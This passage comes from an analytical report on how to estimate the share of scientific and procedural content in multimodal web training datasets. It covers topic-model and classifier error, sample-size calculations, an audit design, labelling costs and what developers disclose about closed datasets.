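Some published percentages come from filters meant to find pages for closer inspection or removal, and these can be much larger than the share of pages about the subject. Hojel and colleagues, for example, used a subject code for mathematics that selected 0.5% of pages and found 98.0% of the pages from 42 websites they had identified as mathematical. A simpler classifier had to select 47.9% of all pages to find about as many, which is far more than the share of pages about mathematics.

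The same caution applies to the safety filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which looks for text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, which caught 8.42% of the documents used in the main part of training and 9.36% of those used in a shorter final part. In one version of the experiment, they then ran a trained classifier on the flagged documents from the final part and removed only those it labeled relevant, which made up 4.96% of all documents in that part.

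The classifier therefore cleared about 47% of the documents that the word list had flagged in that part. Those flags were false alarms if the classifier was right, but it makes mistakes too, so 47% is not a measured error rate. The 4.96% may also overstate how common the subject is, since the team preferred removing harmless documents to missing relevant ones.

The near match between the 8.42% and the 8.4% for Science & Technology after DCLM-fasttext is a coincidence, even though the training text in *Deep Ignorance* apparently came from a collection built with that filter. The 8.42% is the share of documents that contain certain words, while the 8.4% is the share of text whose main topic is any science, including physics and mathematics. A health page or news story can contain the listed words, and most physics pages probably don't.

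A keyword filter can greatly overstate how common a rare subject is. Suppose a collection has a million pages, of which 2,000 teach chemistry, and a filter flags any page with two words from a list such as "acid", "solution" and "indicator". It flags 1,900 of the chemistry pages, but also 5% of the others, including advertisements for skin cream. In total it flags 51,800 pages, or 5.2% of the collection, although only 0.2% of the pages teach chemistry.

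### Applying the figures to illustrated pages

These text figures can be applied to MMC4 and OBELICS mainly because all the datasets draw on Common Crawl (MMC4 through C4). *Essential-Web v1.0* covers 2013 to 2024, which includes the Common Crawl snapshots used for both, so the collections probably share many pages.

Subjects labeled in all three collections offer a rough test. The MMC4 figures below come from its 30-topic model, and the OBELICS figures from its 20-topic model.

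| Subject | WebOrganizer | MMC4 | OBELICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 3.6% | 3.31% | 2.08% |
| Education | 5.5% | 2.39% | 5.11% |
| Cars and transport | 2.7% | 3.20% | 4.18% |

The figures are similar in scale, but the largest in each row is 1.5 to 2.3 times the smallest. Some of that difference comes from comparing topic weights with shares of text, and from categories that don't match exactly. For example, MMC4's car topic also includes the words "camera" and "phone". Rarer subjects could differ more, because a few misplaced pages would have a larger effect.

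The requirement that a page have usable images is one likely source of real differences. Only 31.5% of C4's pages passed this test for MMC4. If scientific tutorials made up 0.15% of the original pages, their share would rise to 0.24% if half of them passed and fall to about 0.10% if only a fifth did. Nobody has reported the pass rate for any subject. Recipes probably pass often because cooks often photograph their food, whereas many worksheets and abstracts have no pictures.

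The filters also differ. OBELICS favours text resembling Wikipedia, and the two quality filters above show how strongly such preferences can change the share of science. OBELICS can also delete a page's numbered steps, so a text audit could correctly classify the original page as a tutorial even though the OBELICS version is no longer one.

Crawl dates may also affect the mix of subjects. *Essential-Web v1.0* combines eleven years of crawls, while MMC4's text comes from a single month. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) ran classifiers for science, education, technology and medicine on pages from two Common Crawl snapshots rather than on an already filtered collection. Running the same classifiers on the snapshots behind MMC4 and OBELICS would show how much the subjects had changed before either team applied its own filters.

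Labeling the text of the illustrated datasets themselves would be more direct. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes using WebOrganizer's categories beyond their original collection, to compare Romanian and English pages. Applying WebOrganizer's classifiers to OBELICS would avoid guessing how many scientific tutorials passed the image and text filters, but it wouldn't count depicted procedures, because the classifiers read only a page's text and address.

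## Why the estimates differ, and what a sound estimate would need

Estimates of technical content in these datasets run from under 0.1% to over 16%. Each has its own categories, unit and method:

| Dataset | Unit | Method | Sample | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4 | Topic weight | 30-topic model | 22,000 documents | Research | 1.43% |
| MMC4 | Topic weight | 30-topic model | 22,000 documents | Engineering | 2.81% |
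| OBELICS | Topic weight (probably) | 200-topic model | 100,000 documents | Physical science | 0.35% |
| OBELICS | Topic weight (probably) | 200-topic model | 100,000 documents | Eight technical topics | 3.51% |
| MINT-1T PDFs | Documents or topic weight | 200-topic model, sorted by GPT-4 | 100,000 documents | Science | Over half |
| CC-3M or CC-12M | Image-text pairs | Captions plus image tags | Whole dataset | Lab coats | At least 0.08% |
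| HowTo100M | Clips | Search category | Whole dataset | School subjects | 0.45% |
| HowTo100M | Clips | Search category | Whole dataset | All technical work, including repairs | 16.2% |
| Multimodal Textbook | Videos | Search topic | Whole dataset | Chemistry lessons | 6.0% |
| LAION-BVD | Videos | Platform category | Up to 80 million videos | Science | At most 10% |
| Common Crawl text | Tokens (probably) | Trained classifier | 200 billion tokens | Science and technology | 4.1% |
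| Common Crawl text | Tokens (probably) | Product of two shares | 200 billion tokens | Scientific tutorials | 0.15% |

Most of these figures describe subject matter. Only the last row combines a technical subject with instructions, and its figure is calculated rather than counted. No row measures depicted procedures, although the HowTo100M rows come closest.

### Causes of disagreement

The widest gaps between estimates come from how they define technical work. In HowTo100M, the share counted as technical rises 36-fold if the definition includes car and household repair as well as school subjects. Definitions of "procedure" can also differ. For *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents understand instructions, researchers collected 10,305 methods from wikiHow and had GPT-4.1 keep only those with a specific objective and an ordered sequence of steps. It rejected about a third of the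 methods, including advice that was merely laid out as steps, whereas a count of wikiHow pages would have treated them all as procedures.

The estimates also differ because some use broader categories than others. A software setting often determines how broad the categories are, which is why only one of the two OBELICS tables has a separate topic for physical science.

Two estimates can agree about content and still report different shares because they count different units. *From Panel to Pixel* (2025) describes 364,216 figures from biomedical papers, which split into 1,303,950 panels. If plots tend to have more panels than photographs do, they will make up a larger share of panels than of figures. Steps are even harder to count. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) covers several existing collections of procedures, and it counts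 steps in the repair guides, spans of text in the government documents and single operations in the laboratory protocols. "Add the indicator and swirl the flask" could be one step or two operations. The paper also states that its selection of collections is not a probability sample, so its totals can't represent procedures in general.

Datasets drawn from different sources do differ in content, but the software that extracts the text can exaggerate the differences. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that one common style of heading appears in 0.12% of documents in FineWeb, a large web collection, and in 33.3% of documents in a set of PDFs that a vision model converted to text. PDFs may well have more headings than web pages, but a 280-fold difference is implausible, so FineWeb's pipeline evidently loses most of them. An auditor who searched FineWeb for sections headed "Method"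 would find very few, however many the original pages had.

The remaining cause is measurement error, which few of the studies quantify for technical material. Verma and colleagues quantified it for people and art styles, and found the named subject in only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned it. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how accurately their filters classified the actual training documents, because labelling enough of them would have been too difficult. They inferred that the filters caught most of the relevant text because the model scored near random on a test of hazardous biology. That score is reasonable evidence that the filters worked for their purpose, but it gives little indication of how many irrelevant documents they flagged, and these false positives can make up most of an estimate when the subject is rare.

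### Which figures can be compared

| Figures | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science in web text before and after quality filtering (4.1%, 8.4%, 15.8%) | Yes | Same original pages, same labels, same unit |
| School subjects and home repairs in HowTo100M | Yes, as shares of search results | Both depend on wikiHow's list of tasks |
| Science in OBELICS and in MINT-1T's web pages and PDFs | In direction only | Same method, but possibly separate topic models |
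| Research in MMC4 (1.43%) and physical science in OBELICS (0.35%) | No | Different topics, from models of different sizes |
| Physical science in OBELICS (0.35%) and school subjects in HowTo100M (0.45%) | No | One reflects words on pages, the other a list of searches |
| Physical science in OBELICS (0.35%) and scientific tutorials in web text (0.15%) | No | Only the tutorial figure requires instructions |

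The MMC4 and OBELICS figures don't show which collection has more science, even though both come from topic models of illustrated web pages. MMC4's figure is four times as large, but the average topic in its model is 6.7 times as wide as in the larger OBELICS model, which could produce a gap of that size on its own. Relative to the average topic, Research in MMC4 is smaller (0.43 of the average) than physical science in OBELICS (0.70), but that doesn't show that OBELICS has more science either. A sound comparison would require fitting one model to a mixture of both collections, or labeling pages from each with the same classifier.

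### How many documents a random sample needs

The most direct way to estimate a share is to read a random sample. If 0.35% of a dataset's documents were about physical science, a sample of 250, the number that OBELICS's developers inspected by hand, would contain about 0.9 such documents on average (250 × 0.0035). The 0.35% is only an assumption for the arithmetic, because the OBELICS figure is probably a topic weight.

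Finding no relevant documents in a sample would not prove that the dataset contains none. If their true share is p, the chance of finding none in n documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 250, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%, so finding none would only show, with 95% confidence, that the share is below about 1.2%, more than three times the assumed value. This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, which gives 1.5% for the 200 documents that Zhu and colleagues checked.

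For an estimate that falls within a given fraction r of the true share 95% of the time, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (r² × p)

With p = 0.0035 and r = 0.2, this comes to about 27,000 documents. Rarer subjects need larger samples:

| True share | Documents needed for an estimate within 20% | Within 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.51% | 2,600 | 420 |
| 0.35% | 27,000 | 4,400 |
| 0.15% | 64,000 | 10,000 |
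| 0.05% | 192,000 | 31,000 |

Each sample in the 20% column should contain between 90 and 100 relevant documents, and an auditor could keep reading until that many turn up. The size of the full dataset makes almost no difference, so auditing a billion documents takes about as much reading as auditing ten million.

The OBELICS paper used 100,000 random documents for its topic models, more than three times as many as this calculation requires for a good estimate. However, the documents have no labels showing whether they are about science.

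### What a classifier adds, and how it fails

Few teams can afford to have people read 27,000 documents, so most would use a classifier. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of relevant documents that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant documents that it flags by mistake. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the results for a million documents would be:

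| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 3,150 | 350 | 3,500 |
| Everything else | 9,965 | 986,535 | 996,500 |
| Total | 13,115 | 986,885 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.31% of the documents, nearly four times the true share of relevant ones, and only 24% of those flags are correct. It misclassifies few documents overall, but irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones 285 to 1, so even a low error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

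If both error rates are known, a simple correction recovers the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that is (1.31% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.35%.

In practice the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose that the auditor tests the classifier on 1,000 irrelevant documents and it wrongly flags 10. The best estimate of the false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected share depends heavily on which value is right:

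| False-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.91% |
| 0.8% | 0.57% |
| 1.0% | 0.35% |
| 1.2% | 0.13% |
| 1.8% | −0.55% |

A negative share is impossible, so the correction gives no usable answer at the upper end of the range. Errors in the sensitivity affect the result much less. If the sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected share would be 0.39%.

To bring the corrected share within 20% of the truth, the auditor would have to test the classifier on nearly 100,000 irrelevant documents, several times the 27,000 they were trying to avoid reading. For a rare subject, using a classifier with this correction can therefore take more human labels than using no classifier.

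The error rates may also differ between sources, so a false-positive rate measured on journal articles might be badly wrong for forum posts or shopping pages. O'Brien and colleagues found that their weaker and stronger filters mostly agreed on scientific sources but often disagreed about documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

### The closest thing to a direct audit

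Nobody seems to have published an audit of laboratory procedures in any of these image or video datasets. The closest work covers procedures of all kinds, but only in text. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) extracted step-by-step instructions from web pages to test how well language models give instructions and to train them to do it better.

They started with 980,000 pages from DCLM, a filtered web collection. All of the pages had the format label Tutorial from the WebOrganizer classifier, and the team sampled equally from 14 topics. GPT-4.1 looked for an ordered procedure on each page and extracted its goal and steps. Simple rules then dropped procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, or with a lot of repeated wording. After that, GPT-4.1 removed several other kinds:

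- procedures that depend on a particular company, product or person
- pure calculations
- instructions for clicking through software
- open-ended creative tasks
- lists in which the order doesn't matter
- procedures that make no sense

After a final check, 351,162 procedures remained, from 189,000 websites.

Chang and colleagues also ran the main stages on other kinds of page. This smaller comparison is more informative for an audit, because it shows how many pages of each kind still count as the definition tightens:

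| Kind of page | Contains an ordered procedure | Also has 5 to 15 steps, without much repetition | Also passes the content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 86.87% | 70.46% | 24.46% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 49.02% | 31.75% | 17.67% |
| Knowledge article | 35.47% | 23.72% | 16.54% |
| Personal blog | 34.48% | 25.41% | 14.26% |
| Non-fiction writing | 33.65% | 24.80% | 13.65% |
| Academic writing | 29.20% | 23.21% | 16.29% |

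A tutorial is three times as likely as an academic page to contain a procedure under the loosest definition, but only one and a half times as likely under the strictest. Changing the definition can therefore alter how sources compare as well as the overall total. One likely reason the difference shrinks is that many web tutorials are about software, which the content filter removes.

The table also suggests that the 0.15% estimate for scientific tutorials misses a good deal of procedural content. Tutorials make up 3.6% of unfiltered web text, and academic writing makes up 2.7%. Multiplying each share by its rate in the loosest column gives 3.1% for procedures in tutorials and 0.8% for procedures in academic writing. These figures are very rough, because the shares are probably of tokens, while the rates are of pages from a different, filtered collection. Academic pages could account for much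 more of the laboratory content than this ratio implies, since research papers describe experiments far more often than they describe recipes or home repairs.

These percentages don't estimate how common procedures are on the web, because the sample deliberately includes as many pages about religion as about food. The filters are also better suited to a test for language models than to counting procedures. The four-sentence titration that passed the OBELICS filters would fail here for having too few steps, and a full laboratory protocol could easily fail for having more than 15. The yield for tutorials also varied, from 36% of pages in the main run to 24% in the comparison before its final check.

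The procedures include some laboratory work. The ten largest sources for the science, mathematics and technology topic include OpenWetWare, a wiki where biologists share laboratory methods, with 167 procedures, and Science Buddies, a site for school science projects, with 121. But the paper's sample procedure for this topic is a numerical method for tracing a particle through a moving fluid, so the topic total would be a poor count of experiments. Because the procedures have topic labels, someone could pick out the laboratory work from the science ones fairly quickly.

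### A design for an audit

An audit needs a written definition before anyone looks at the data. It should settle borderline cases, such as whether a method counts if it omits the quantities, or whether a photograph of clean glassware counts as a depicted procedure. Each item should be assessed separately for technical subject matter, procedural content and depicted procedure, and the results should report the three separately. The labels in *From Panel to Pixel* show why subject and depiction need different questions. Every figure in that dataset is biomedical, but the labels record whether it is a plot, a microscope image or a chemical diagram, and none of those types shows a person carrying out a step.

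The auditor would then divide the dataset by source, for example into web pages, PDFs and research papers, and run a cheap classifier within each. The classifier's job is to sort documents into likely and unlikely groups. Its own count doesn't enter the estimate. People label a random sample from every group, including documents that the classifier did not flag, and the estimate is

share = sum over all groups of (group's share of the dataset × share of its sample that is relevant)

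This removes the need to know the classifier's error rates. If the classifier is bad, the estimate becomes less precise but stays correct on average.

With the classifier from the earlier example, labelling about 1,000 flagged documents and 3,600 unflagged ones would give the same theoretical precision as labelling 27,000 random documents. I would still label more of the unflagged group. Among 3,600 unflagged documents, the auditor should expect only one or two relevant ones, and each adds 0.03 percentage points to the estimate, so the result depends heavily on chance. Among 10,000, the auditor should expect between three and four, and the total to label, about 11,000, is still well under half of 27,000.

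Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used part of this design to look for biology preprints that might need extra security review, working only from titles and abstracts. A keyword list selected 2,361 of 52,713 preprints, and GPT-4.1 scored the 1,000 most recent three times each. As a control, a model also scored 500 preprints that the list had not selected. These averaged 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 5, far below the selected preprints, so the keyword list was evidently selecting preprints from the right area.

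Many audits leave out a control like this, but 500 documents are too few to show what the keywords missed. Even if none of the 500 had been relevant, up to 0.6% of the unselected preprints, or about 300 papers, could still be relevant under the 3 ÷ n rule. Choosing the most recent 1,000 rather than a random sample also makes the results harder to apply to the rest.

The design would need some changes for images and videos. A depicted procedure belongs to an image or clip rather than a whole document, so the auditor should sample documents first, then images within them, and record how many images each document has. Those counts, which are currently missing, would also make it possible to convert a share of documents into a share of images. Images that no longer download should be counted separately.

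### Cost and disagreement between labellers

Labeling documents with a model is cheap. Chang and colleagues spent $5,717 processing their 980,000 pages, about 0.6 cents each. At that rate, 27,000 documents would cost about $160, and all 141 million in OBELICS would cost more than $800,000. Both figures would be higher if the model also read the images.

Human labels cost much more. When Chang and colleagues had people judge whether model-written instructions would work, their software made each person spend at least 90 seconds on an example. If three people spent 90 seconds each on every document, 27,000 documents would take about 2,000 hours, and the 4,600 in the smaller grouped sample about 350. Answering three questions about a document with several pictures could easily take longer, and chemists or engineers would be expensive to hire.

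Paid experts may still disagree. For *StepBench*, three people checked each of 200 decisions about what counted as a well-defined procedure, and GPT-4.1 matched the majority on 82% of them. Chang and colleagues found that five language models matched the human majority 76.5% to 83% of the time on a different task, spotting serious mistakes in instructions. The people who labelled web pages for Hojel and colleagues agreed with one another only moderately.

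A model can also give different answers when it is run repeatedly on the same material. Sharma and colleagues measured the consistency of their three repeat runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across 17 criteria, and only eight criteria reached 0.67, a common minimum for tentative conclusions. The results also depended on which model was used. The selected preprints averaged 1.16 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Newer models may be more consistent, but an auditor would have to check that on the categories being audited.

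Small errors by human labellers have the same effect as a classifier's false positives. If the labellers wrongly mark one irrelevant document in 200 as physical science, the estimate will be 0.85% when the true share is 0.35%. These errors are easy to correct, because a sample of 27,000 would contain only about 230 positive labels at that rate, and a second group of experts could review them all. Relevant documents that the labellers miss are harder to find, because they are scattered among nearly 27,000 others. The auditor could have two people independently label part of that group and report how often one found a relevant document that the other missed.

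Reporting how often labelers disagreed matters as much as resolving their disagreements. If four fifths of the positive labels are unanimous, readers can take the estimate fairly literally, but if labelers split on most of them, the definition is probably too vague, and a larger sample won't fix that.

### What developers disclose about closed datasets

All of this requires access to the data, and the datasets used to train the strongest commercial models are closed. For some earlier closed datasets, developers published little more than the size. According to *OBELICS*, the collection of illustrated web pages used to train DeepMind's Flamingo model has 43 million documents and 185 million images, and the one used for Microsoft's KOSMOS-1 has 71 million documents. *OBELICS* adds that little information is available about the content of either collection or how the developers filtered it.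 A table in *MINT-1T* lists 400 billion tokens of illustrated web pages for each of two more closed models, MM1 and Chameleon, but gives no image or document counts.

Even a dataset's reported size can be unreliable when other researchers repeat it. For CM3, a closed collection from Meta, Zhu and colleagues list 25 million images in 61 million documents, while *MINT-1T* lists 373 million images in 10.7 million documents. Both give 223 billion tokens. The average is 0.4 images per document by the first count and 35 by the second, so researchers can't use these figures to convert a share of documents into a share of images.

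More recent technical reports, such as those for MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL, describe how the developers selected or sorted documents but don't give the share of each subject. LAION argues that independent research on video is limited because large video datasets are increasingly concentrated in a few mostly American technology companies.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) shows how much more a developer can disclose. The team behind these Swiss models keeps a public inventory of its image and audio datasets. For each one, it lists the exact version, download script, processing steps, licence filters and the training stages that used it. An outsider could use the inventory to rebuild and audit much of the training data, except for images that have since disappeared from the web. The inventory itself doesn't describe what the images show.

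The European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosure from closed developers as well. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template asks for the size of the data in broad ranges for each medium, the names of large public datasets, and a list of the websites that supplied the most scraped content. Most companies must list the top 10% of domains, but smaller ones can list fewer.

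That list is much longer than the one published for MMC4, which names 50 websites. In MMC4, the top 10% of domains supply 77% of the documents and 89% of the images. An auditor could visit a random sample of the listed domains and estimate how many are technical. But this estimate would describe websites, and the auditor would not know how many pages the developer took from each site or which pages were kept after filtering. The list would also leave out many small sites. The template doesn't ask for a breakdown by subject, although a developer that has already classified its pages could publish one without releasing any of the data.
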